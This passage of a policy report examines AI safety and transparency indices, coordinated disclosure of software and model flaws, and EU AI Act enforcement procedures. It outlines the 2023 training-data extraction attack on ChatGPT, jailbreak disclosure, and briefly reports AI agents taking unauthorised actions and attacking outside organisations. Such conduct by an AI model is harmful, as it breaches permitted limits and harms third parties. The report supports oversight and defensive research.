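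The institute's method has the advantage of speed. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, evidence collection for the winter 2025 edition closed on 8 November, and the index came out on 2 December. Even so, it did not cover Google's Gemini 3 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The introduction to the summer 2026 report mentions GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed on 26 June, more than three weeks after the panel's evidence closed. Readers could easily assume that the grades take account of it. The transparency index is slower. The edition published in December 2025 rated models that companies had chosen in May, including OpenAI's o3, although OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August.

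A fixed closing date also treats companies equally. If raters accept late information from companies that reply, those companies get credit for newer work than companies that don't. The transparency index limits this problem by fixing which model it rates, so companies can fill gaps in the information about that model but can't substitute a better one.

### What silence can mean

Companies have become less willing to take part in the transparency index. The researchers contacted 19 developers for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and received 14 reports. In 2025 they contacted 23 and received seven. Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined, while Stability AI and Zhipu AI did not answer, and none of these nine received a score. A company that the raters consider less important can therefore avoid a low score by not taking part, but xAI and Mistral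 could not.

The safety index has had steadier participation. Cumming (2025) reports in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five of eight companies answered the survey for the winter 2025 edition. In summer 2026, five of nine answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer, though xAI had done so before.

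A zero on an indicator in the transparency index sometimes reflects a refusal to disclose information, not a failure to reply. Anthropic disclosed nothing on 27 indicators and wrote that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged on 33 indicators that it did not publish the information, and Google did so on 30. The companies received no points for these replies.

Other companies may lack time. One told the researchers that its team was too busy to prepare a report. That would be a weak excuse for a large developer, but answering 100 questions across several departments is a lot of work for a small one. Correcting a draft should take less effort. Anthropic and DeepSeek didn't write their own reports but responded to the drafts they were sent. Anthropic scored 46 points, more than OpenAI and Meta, which had written their own.

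A company may also disclose nothing on a topic because it has nothing to report. In 2024, several companies explained that they did not pay people to create training data. Without that explanation, an outsider might suspect them of hiding information about their workers' pay.

Finally, the raters may have missed public information. For the six companies without reports of their own, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search for evidence. On average, the agent found relevant information that the human team had missed on 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The researchers combined the results, so some of these gaps did not affect the final scores. But a team that relied only on its own search, and heard nothing from the company, could have marked the company down for not disclosing information it had already published.

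The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Six of the indicators offer a partial test of whether the companies without reports are simply more secretive. These indicators depend on things that are public by nature, such as terms of use or a model's downloadable files, so a company can score on them without writing to anyone. Companies with their own reports earned an average of 4.6 of these six points, and the others earned 3.5.

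The companies that wrote no report were about a quarter behind on indicators where a report should make no difference, and more than half behind overall. This suggests that they were less open to begin with and that the missing reports also lowered their scores. The test is rough because it covers only 13 companies, and the six easy indicators may understate how much the two groups differ on harder ones.

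### Whether silence should count as zero

A zero on the transparency index is easy to defend whether the company refused to release the information or ran out of time, because the index measures whether the public has that information. The score is misleading only if a reader takes it as a sign of bad faith.

Leaving unanswered questions out of the score would also reward companies for withholding. If raters divided a company's points by the number of questions it answered, a company with satisfactory answers to only 40 of 100 questions could answer just those 40 and get a perfect score. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) presents the index as a way to encourage developers to share more, and this rule would work against that.

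The argument is weaker for the safety index, where silence is only indirect evidence of how a company behaves. A developer might test its models carefully and publish nothing about it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor safety work. It sets no rule for missing evidence, so panel members decide how to treat it, and they have disagreed. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. Z.ai had answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud had not and got a D-, so answering did not guarantee a better grade.

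Not answering the survey can count against a company twice in this index, because answering is itself one of the ten information-sharing indicators. If every indicator and every area had equal weight, the difference between an A and an F on that indicator would change the overall score by 4 ÷ 60, or about 0.07 points. xAI scored 0.65 and a D- corresponds to 0.7, so under those assumptions it could have avoided an F by returning the survey. But the panel chooses its own weights, and it had much more serious criticisms of xAI, including large gaps in the company's tests for dangerous capabilities.

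Answering a rater's questions can also hurt a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The report then recommended that OpenAI assess these risks earlier. The other companies may do the same or worse, but they gave the panel nothing so specific to criticise. If raters gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt, OpenAI would have been better off saying nothing.

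The institute does not rate how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish the information. The panel therefore doesn't have to guess, but companies can avoid a rating on any subject if all of them publish nothing about it. The transparency index includes questions even when companies rarely disclose the answers. In 2025, none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model, so all of them got a zero on that question.

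Chinese companies are also difficult to rate because they may report to the government what American companies publish voluntarily. The institute therefore gives its panel a summary of Chinese rules. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra search, and they acknowledge that some of their indicators may reflect American or Western assumptions.

The objections companies have put on record mostly concern disclosure itself. Google argued that publishing the computing power used in training could reveal trade secrets and help attackers copy its models. Google got no point for this explanation, although IBM and Writer published the figure for their models. Another company, which the researchers do not name, declined to take part because it considered this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21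 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which counts against that objection.

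## Ninety-day deadlines for flaws reported in released systems

Companies in the transparency index had a week to respond to their draft scores. A researcher who finds a security flaw in released software often gives the company about three months, because the company must fix the flaw as well as reply. The researcher needs no special access and can test for as long as they like, so the response period is the only time limit. The researcher also decides what to publish and when, whereas OpenAI could redact METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

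### From private report to publication

Security researchers call the procedure *coordinated disclosure*. With a deadline, it has four steps:

1. The researcher privately sends the company a technical description of the flaw and the date on which they will publish it.
2. The company acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and judges how serious it is.
3. The company writes and tests a fix and delivers it to users, sometimes with the researcher's help.
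4. The researcher publishes the details on the set date, whether or not a fix exists.

The last step is the controversial one. In an older form of coordinated disclosure, the company chose the publication date, on the view that publishing before a fix needlessly exposes users to attack. Google Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, says its researchers had tried this for over a decade, but many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed.

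Project Zero now gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If a company meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details. A company that commits to delivering a fix by day 104 can get 14 extra days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days, with up to three more on request.

| What the company does about an ordinary flaw | When Project Zero publishes the details |
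|---|---|
| Fixes it on day 40 | Day 70 |
| Fixes it on day 100, after getting the extra 14 days | Day 120 |
| Has no fix by day 90 and cannot promise one by day 104 | Day 90 |
| Says it will not fix it | At once, with an assessment of the company's response |

Willis (2021) explains why Project Zero added the 30 days. In 2020 the team published a flaw's details on day 90 even when the company had fixed it much earlier. The team hoped companies would finish sooner and leave users more time to install the fix, but companies' repair times did not change much. Companies also kept objecting that the details came out before most users had protected themselves, so the team added a separate period for installation. Willis expected to shorten the two periods to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but Project Zero still uses 90 and 30.

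In July 2025 the team began publishing an early notice about a week after it reports a flaw. The notice names the company and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025) says this is meant to help businesses that depend on someone else's fix. For example, when a chip maker repairs its driver, phone makers still have to add the repair to their own software, and they can now see that one may be coming. The notice contains no technical details that would help an attacker. Willis accepts that it may bring unwelcome attention to companies with no such businesses downstream, but says they account for a minority of the team's reports.

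### How quickly companies fix software

Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero recorded 1,927 flaws under the 90-day rule. Companies fixed 85% within 90 days and another 12% in the extra 14 days. The team published the remaining 60, or 3%, without a fix. It extended the deadline beyond what its rules allow in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design, which took 216 days.

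The average time to fix a flaw fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 days for 2020 and 52 for 2021, according to Schoen (2022). The 2020 and 2021 averages cover only 87 and 63 flaws, and the researchers may have looked at different products each year, so part of the fall could be due to chance.

More recent figures are less favorable to Google. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero listed 46 flaws from that year whose 90 days had run out. Companies had resolved 40 of them, three after day 90. Five of the six still open were in Google's own Android or Pixel products, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Project Zero evidently applies its deadline to Google too, but the deadline guarantees only that a flaw will be published, whether or not it has been fixed.

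It is harder to tell whether deadlines make companies faster. Project Zero reports that one company's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But it also understands that some companies prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. If so, part of the gain may come from delaying fixes for other flaws.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, used a broader set of flaws from two public databases. They found that once a flaw became public, the chance of the company releasing a fix at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times. Suppose 4% of unfixed flaws would otherwise get a fix each week. Half would then have one after about 17 weeks. At 10% a week, it would take about seven. (The 4% is invented.)

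That estimate depends on comparing flaws of similar severity. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, plotted the study's data, which it dates to 2001–2003, and found that publicly disclosed flaws took longer to fix. It suggests that this is because researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately and companies deal with those first. After adjusting for severity, the post concludes that privately reported flaws take 35% longer to fix on average. This figure looks unreliable because the post's model estimates the rate at which fixes arrive, and the post interprets a higher rate for private reports as a longer wait.

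Arora and colleagues may be right about what happens after a flaw is published. But companies fix nearly all the flaws Project Zero reports before publication, so most of its effect has to come from the threat of publication.

### ChatGPT's training data

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities used the 90-day convention in 2023 for a flaw in ChatGPT. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that the model could reveal text it had memorised in training. The researchers recovered more than ten thousand examples for about $200. The model had appeared to reveal almost no training data when tested with earlier methods, so a reviewer who relied on those methods would have given it a good result.

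The researchers came across the flaw on 11 July but did not realise at first that the output was training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models in the study, although the attack on ChatGPT did not work on any other commercial model they tested.

OpenAI had made changes by the time the paper came out. When 404 Media tried the published attack, ChatGPT refused the request. But The Decoder tried it on a version of the same model through Microsoft's Azure cloud service and reported that it still seemed to work. Azure's customers were in much the same position as the phone makers Willis describes, because a change at OpenAI did not necessarily protect them.

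Refusing a request also leaves the memorised text in the model, so a different prompt might still extract it. Nasr and colleagues concluded that the usual alignment training does not eliminate memorisation. OpenAI had 90 days to respond, but removing the cause might have required training a new model.

The wait did not keep the flaw entirely secret. In early August, before OpenAI had heard from the team, several other people independently found the behaviour, and at least one posted about it on Twitter. They also did not recognise the output as training data. A longer delay would have given OpenAI more time, but it would also have given others more time to work out what they had found.

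### Why software deadlines fit AI badly

AI developers should need less time than software companies to deliver a fix to users. Delivery accounts for much of the time in software. In Schoen's figures for WebKit, the engine of Apple's browser, a public fix appeared after 12 days on average but took another 61 to reach users. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it for everyone at once. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say companies can usually implement a fix once they learn of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Ninety days may be far too long when the fix is a simple filter.

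It is hard to decide what counts as a fix for a model. A software patch usually removes the faulty code, and the attack stops working. A model's responses vary between attempts, so a developer may only make the bad response rarer. Suppose a researcher repeats a jailbreak 100 times after the repair and it never succeeds. By the 3/*n* rule, it could still work up to 3% of the time, and at that rate someone who tried 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The researcher and the developer would need to agree before the deadline on what rate is low enough.

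A flaw may also return in the next model. When Project Zero finds a variant of a flaw it has already reported, it adds the details to the old report, which may already be public, and does not set a new deadline. This gives companies a good reason to repair the underlying fault. If an AI developer released a new model without testing for a flaw it knew about, another 90 days would reward it for not testing, even if it argued that the new model is a different system and needs new work.

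Some flaws affect several developers, who may not fix them at the same time. If nine companies have protected their users by day 90 and a tenth has not, publishing exposes the tenth company's users, but waiting lets the slowest company set the date for all. Telling every affected developer early can also cause problems. Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports beyond the company responsible for the fix, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks and slower repairs.

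The most awkward cases are disputes over whether a flaw exists. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with companies about severity. A bug that lets a stranger take over a phone is clearly a flaw, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a model's medical advice is too cautious. If a researcher followed Project Zero's rule and published as soon as the company declined to make a change, the company would lose the rest of its response period for disagreeing. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI described, Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face proposed a version of coordinated disclosure for AI that includes a process for adjudicating such disputes.

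Others at the workshop thought the existing system needed less change. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, said that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Jonathan Spring of the American cybersecurity agency CISA wanted the two handled together. Their view suits cases like the ChatGPT one, where the researchers could check the output word for word against published text, but is much less suited to disputes about bias or bad advice.

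### A reporting system for AI

More than 30 AI researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed their own system in 2025. Some of them had worked on the ChatGPT case. According to Stanford HAI, they argued that companies' own teams and approved contractors had missed much of what goes wrong, partly because many flaws appear only when millions of people use a model.

The proposal has three parts, according to MIT News. Researchers would use a standard form to report flaws, large developers would provide the infrastructure for outsiders to disclose them, and a shared system would pass reports between developers whose models might have the same problem. The plan would also give outsiders permission to probe the models, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Longpre described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West", with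 some people posting their jailbreaks on social media.

Permission matters because a deadline doesn't help someone who is too afraid of a ban to send the report. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) argued that this threat discouraged safety research, and a follow-up, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council told the Stanford workshop that existing legal protections cover tests of software security, and that lawmakers need to extend them explicitly to tests for problems such as discrimination and harmful output.

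Developers had adopted only parts of such a system by late 2026. OpenAI invites good-faith researchers to report security flaws and pays rewards for some of them. According to CyberScoop, it also selects members of a red-team network for wider testing and decides which of them to use, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy sets out what it considers good-faith security research. Outsiders can send reports through these programmes, but each company writes its own rules.

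In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard commitment that companies can use to authorise AI testing and protect the testers. It extends a 2022 commitment for software research, which HackerOne says is widely used. The 2026 version protects researchers only if the company whose model they test adopts it, because HackerOne cannot waive another company's right to sue.

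In July 2026 Longpre and two colleagues released FLARE-AI, a system that lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose model and sends the report to every organisation affected. It comes close to the shared system in the 2025 proposal. However, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) report in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports at this demonstration stage. A month after the release, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks.

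### Delay against exposure

The evidence that companies delay when they can choose the date comes mainly from Project Zero's experience. The team changed its policy because of that experience, so it is not neutral, but Arora and colleagues' results also suggest that publicity speeds up repairs. Neither source measures the quality of the repairs. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, a theoretical paper, treats the length of the protected period as affecting both the speed and the quality of a fix. Project Zero has seen first fixes that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw, so a company that rushes to meet day 90 may have to fix the flaw again.

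There is less evidence on exposure. Project Zero says that publishing a few unfixed flaws has no real short-term effect on what attackers can do. It argues that a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, that anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw, and that a fix usually follows soon after the deadline. It gives no counts of attacks to support this. The third reason has also looked weaker since 2026, when the two oldest Pixel flaws were still open 141 days after their deadline.

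A rough calculation shows why the policy could still protect users overall. Suppose a deadline cuts the average time to a fix from 180 days to 60. Out of 100 flaws, companies fix 97, and the other three stay open for 30 days after publication. Users gain 97 × 120 = 11,640 days without a hidden flaw, at the price of 3 × 30 = 90 days with a public one. Publication would have to make a flaw about 130 times as dangerous per day to cancel the gain. If companies could fix only 50 of the 100, the gain would be 6,000 days and the price 1,500, and a flaw would only have to become four times as dangerous. (The 180 and 30 days are assumptions, while the other figures are close to Project Zero's.)

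Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for AI, so it is unclear which of these cases is closer to the truth. Publishing a jailbreak is probably more dangerous than publishing a typical software flaw, because some jailbreaks are ordinary text that anyone can copy and use without further engineering. Flaws may also harm people who don't use the product. In the ChatGPT case, text from the training data could include the contact details of people who had never used the product.

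Researchers can reduce the danger by announcing a flaw before publishing how to exploit it. Project Zero's early notice gives only the company, the product and the dates. A researcher with an unfixed jailbreak could likewise announce on day 90 which model it affects and what kind of harm it allows, and keep its wording private until the developer has a fix. The developer would still face public pressure, though probably less than if the full details came out. Outsiders would also find the claim harder to check, so a developer that disputed it would need someone independent to test the jailbreak.

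## The European Union's procedure for findings against model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act, including through fines, against *providers*, the companies that offer general-purpose models. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

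Article 92 of the Act covers the Commission's own tests of a model, and Article 101 covers fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure for both. The Commission published a draft on 12 March 2026, took comments until 9 April and adopted the final text on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August, so the Commission had the powers for eight days without these rules. The rules give a company accused under Article 101 a legal right to a minimum period to answer.

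### Access to the model

A case would normally begin with a request for documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 lets the Commission's AI Office demand these, and that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the first of three designed to be used in escalating order. If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model.

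To do so, it adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must set a time limit for the company to provide access and specify the technical means and conditions. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum for that limit, but the company must act "without undue delay". The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, and can include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its source code, the computers it runs on and anything else the company's employees can access.

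The Commission can also specify how fast the connection must be. This deals with a complaint that testers made to Axios, that usage limits prevented large evaluations in the time they had. Suppose an evaluation consists of 750 runs of two million tokens each. At a million tokens a minute, the model can process them in 25 hours. At a tenth of that speed, it needs more than ten days. (The token figures are invented.)

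No rule fixes how long the testing lasts. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, and for a power to extend them. The final text still leaves the length to the Commission. This is less worrying than it would be in a contracted review, because the company cannot end the test to meet a launch date. Staffing may limit the testing more than time does. According to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety.

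The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Uuk supported this because a company that watched the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, objected in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) that companies need logs to protect their models from attack, as the Act requires for the riskiest models. It suggested controlled test environments instead. The final text says only "disable", while the draft, as quoted by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), said "disable and remove".

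Logging also affects the company's reply, though both sides treated it as a question of security and honest testing. Without logs, the engineers do not know which prompts the evaluators used, so they can't start reproducing a result until the Commission shows them the evidence, which may be months after the test.

### Outside experts and objections to them

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. It may keep a standing list and choose from it without a new selection procedure, which could save weeks in an urgent case. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources, and contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months. Each expert must declare their interests.

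METR and Apollo Research signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. The Commission would have to take those contracts into account before appointing either organization, but it would not have to rule them out. There are so few evaluators that automatically excluding those with such contracts could leave nobody qualified to do the work.

Uuk recognised this problem and proposed that people with past ties to AI companies be allowed to serve until 2 August 2028, as long as they had no current ones. After that, a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months would exclude an expert. CCIA Europe was more worried about trade secrets and criticised the draft for letting one expert evaluate several competing companies. A ban on this would require a separate team for each company and make it harder to compare their models. The final text contains neither proposal, though the Commission must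 consider an expert's earlier appointments.

CCIA Europe also complained that companies had no formal way to object to an expert, even though they might know of ties to a competitor or past litigation that the Commission had missed. The final text lets a company submit "reasoned observations". The Commission may then end the appointment if these "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. (The clause on removal cites the wrong paragraph for these observations, probably because the Commission added them after the draft.)

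That is a high standard. The regulation also sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not require testing to stop in the meantime. If a company objected on the fifth day of a 20-day evaluation, the expert could finish before the Commission decided. The company could raise the objection again in its written reply, but by then the findings would rest on that expert's work.

### When the reply period starts

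The Commission can open proceedings if it suspects conduct punishable by a fine under Article 101. It may use its investigative powers before then, so a company may already have answered questions and given evaluators access to its model. The regulation sets no time limit between the opening of proceedings and the *preliminary findings*, the provisional case that the Commission sends the company before any decision.

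The company then has at least 21 days to send its written observations, up from 14 in the draft. The Commission sets the exact limit. The period starts on the working day after the event that triggers it and includes weekends.

Suppose the Commission notifies its findings on Monday 1 March 2027 and allows the minimum period. The period starts on Tuesday 2 March and ends on Monday 22 March, which gives the company 15 working days. Under the draft, it would have ended on Monday 15 March, after 10 working days. If the findings had arrived on a Friday, the period would have started on the following Monday.

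The Commission can extend the time limit if the company asks, with reasons, before the limit expires. It must consider whether the request is well supported and whether more time would harm the investigation. In this example, a request on 23 March would be too late.

The Commission may ignore anything it receives after the deadline, and it treats an electronic document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement. If the deadline were 22 March, a reply sent that evening would be late if the Commission acknowledged it the next morning. The Commission has to acknowledge receipt without delay, but a careful company would still send its reply a day or two early.

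### Reading the file in the same days

The company needs to see the evidence to answer the findings properly. It can ask for access to the Commission's file only after the Commission has notified it of the findings, so the reply period may already be running when the first documents arrive.

The company receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. The rest of the file goes, normally without redactions, to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance. They cannot be its employees, and they may not pass on what they read. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents even from them. The right of access does not cover the internal documents of the Commission or its scientific panel.

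This arrangement resembles the one in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, where a representative could read medical reports that Eldridge could not. It works less well for technical evidence. An outside expert might find a transcript in which a model wrote attack code, and suspect that a filter was off during the test. The engineer who built the filter could probably check this in minutes, but the expert is not allowed to show them the transcript.

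The outside team has one week from receiving access to request a version the company can read or permission to admit more people. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the company could not otherwise defend itself properly. If the person who supplied the document claims it is confidential, they have a week to object. If they do, the Commission can still order disclosure, but no sooner than a week after notifying them.

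The table continues the example, on the assumption that the Commission gives the outside team access to the file after a week and takes each of its own later steps on the first possible day.

| Date in March 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 | The Commission notifies its findings, and the company asks for the file |
| Tuesday 2 | The reply period starts |
| Monday 8 | The outside team receives the unredacted file |
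| Wednesday 10 | The team asks for a version of one document that the company can read, and the Commission tells the document's supplier that it intends to disclose it |
| Monday 15 | Last day for the team's requests |
| Wednesday 17 | The supplier objects, and the Commission orders disclosure |
| Monday 22 | The reply period ends |
| Wednesday 24 | Earliest date the Commission can set for disclosure |

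The company's engineers would see the document only after the reply was due, even though the Commission did not delay. The outside team would have ten working days left after the day it received the file. Under the draft's 14-day minimum it would have had five, so the extra week gives the company time both to wait for the file and to use it.

Reproducing a result could take even longer, because the 750 runs in a 28-day review require 25 days of testing. A large developer could do many more runs at once, but it would first need the original prompts and settings.

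The Commission could prevent most of this by counting the 21 days from the day the outside team receives the file. The regulation does not forbid a later deadline, and the Commission must consider the company's right to be heard when it sets one. But it does not have to wait for the file, so a company in this position would have to ask for an extension by 22 March.

### The written reply and the decision

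The reply may fill 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, which is about 39,000 words at six characters a word, including spaces. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. A company could therefore put test records and the results of repeated runs in an annex, but it has to make its arguments in the 50 pages. That should be enough for a dispute about one incident, but it could be too little if the findings cover several models and the company also disputes whether the Act applies.

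The provider must reply in an official EU language and include translations of any supporting documents that are not in one. A Chinese company whose test records are in Chinese would spend some of the 21 days on translation. The regulation provides only for written observations, not for an oral hearing.

After the reply, the Commission can impose a fine or close the case. The only deadline for either is a limitation period of five years from the end of the conduct. Each request for information or other step in the investigation restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years. If a company broke a rule until 1 September 2026, the Commission could fine it until September 2031. A request sent in October 2026 would extend that to October 2031, and later steps could extend it to September 2036 at the latest. An appeal to the Court of Justice pauses the limitation period.

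The gap between the company's 21 days and the Commission's preparation time is less unfair than it looks, because the company already knows its own model and the Commission starts without that knowledge. But the evidence may be old by the time the company has to answer it. If the Commission takes two years to prepare its findings, the company may have withdrawn the model and the staff who built it may have left. Reproducing a test within 21 days would then be much harder than it would be for a recent model.

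The Commission can reopen a closed case. The draft allowed it to do so "at any time", according to PPC Land. The final text omits those words, but the grounds it lists for reopening, such as misleading information or a significant change in the risks, are only examples, so the change probably makes little difference.

### What the consultation changed

CCIA Europe called 14 days "disproportionately tight" and asked for at least four weeks, with up to two months for complex cases, which it said was in line with EU competition law. Uuk focused on the quality of the evaluation and did not comment on the reply period. The table compares the draft with some of the main requests and the final text.

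| Subject | March draft | Request | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | At least 14 days | CCIA Europe: at least four weeks | At least 21 days |
| Length of reply | 50 pages | CCIA Europe: waivers on request | 50 pages, no waiver |
| Deadline for giving access | Not mentioned | CCIA Europe: a period stated in each request | A time limit in each decision |
| Experts' interests | No declaration | Uuk: public declarations covering three years | A declaration |
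| Removal of experts | No rule | Uuk: removal when independence is compromised | The Commission may remove them |
| Length of evaluation | No rule | Uuk: matched to complexity and risk | No rule |
| Publication of results | No rule | Uuk: a summary with trade secrets removed | No rule |

The Commission settled on a reply period of 21 days, halfway between its draft and the four-week minimum CCIA Europe proposed. Since the Commission can allow more time, the main difference from CCIA Europe's proposal may be that companies have to ask for the fourth week instead of getting it automatically. A company has to persuade the Commission that it needs the extra time, and it has to write that request during the three weeks it already finds too short.

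A longer minimum could also keep a model that breaks the rules on sale for another week, a drawback that CCIA Europe did not discuss. The delay matters little if the Commission has already spent a year on the case, but more if the danger is recent.

Two of CCIA Europe's requests also conflict. It wanted more time for companies to defend themselves, but tighter limits on who can see unredacted documents. A file against one developer may contain secrets that its competitors supplied, so restricting access protects the competitors but makes the accused company's defence harder. Any member of the association could be the accused company or one of the competitors.

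The published summaries Uuk requested would have helped outsiders judge whether the procedure is fair. In METR's investigation at OpenAI, readers at least had a report and an account of its drafts. If the Commission closes a case after reading the company's reply, the regulation does not require it to tell the public what it had alleged or why it changed its mind. Uuk also asked the Commission to keep complainants' identities confidential by default. The regulation protects confidential information in general but has no such rule. A business that builds on a developer's model can complain to the AI Office, but it may fear that the developer will raise its prices or cut off its access.

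### Orders before the company is heard

The Commission can act much faster than this through *interim measures*, temporary orders that it may issue before it opens proceedings. It may do so only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the evidence points at first sight to an infringement. It can, for example, order a company to keep a model off the market. The regulation sets no notice period for the company and no expiry date for the order. The company cannot rely on the right to 21 days, which applies only to preliminary findings, issued later in the process.

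CCIA Europe argued that the Commission had no authority to create this power. It said the AI Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation, which sets the EU's general rules on product safety checks, allow such orders only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. An implementing regulation cannot add powers that the Act does not contain. The objection is serious because the new regulation rests on two provisions of the Act, one on arrangements for evaluations and the other on proceedings for fines, and an order that keeps a model off the market is neither an evaluation nor a fine. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it restrict a model in serious cases, and that an interim order only does so sooner. The Commission kept the power in the final text, and the EU's courts may have to decide whether it is lawful.

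CCIA Europe also objected that providers have no right to be heard first. It wanted the Commission to delete the power or, failing that, to add the hearing rights in the Market Surveillance Regulation and require evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. However, that regulation lets an authority act first in an urgent case and hear the company soon afterwards.

Uuk strongly supported interim measures because failures in one model can spread quickly to every product built on it. He also wanted the Commission to be able to use them after proceedings open, and called the current restriction to the period before then arbitrary. He has a point, since the provision would not cover a new danger that appeared the day after the Commission opened a case. The Commission might even delay opening a case to keep the power available.

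A 21-day wait would defeat the purpose of an emergency order. In AISI's tests of July 2026, agents took all their unauthorised actions within four days. But a few hours' notice would often do little harm and could prevent an expensive mistake. A regulator that saw only the transcripts might have ordered a commercial product off the market because it did not know that AISI had switched off the developers' filters. A call to the developer would have revealed the difference between the tested system and the product.

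Although the regulation has no hearing rule, the right to a hearing in Article 41 of the EU Charter still binds the Commission. A company could argue that even an urgent order requires some chance to respond, however brief. A written rule would be better for both sides. It could, for example, give the company one day to comment where the danger allows it, and otherwise a hearing within a week of the order. Both sides would then know, without going to court, what the Commission must do in an emergency.

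CCIA Europe also warned that interim measures could be technically unworkable for open-source models, whose copies a developer cannot recall.

### The powers in use by December 2026

By early December 2026, the Commission had used its powers to ask questions. On 31 July, before it could compel answers, officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about attacks by the companies' agents on outside organisations, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

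The first formal requests followed in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported them on 26 August. On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies, a step that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes as preliminary to a possible formal investigation.

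The requests covered copyright and the safety and security of models, including outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. By contrast, a company that ignores the transparency index only loses points.

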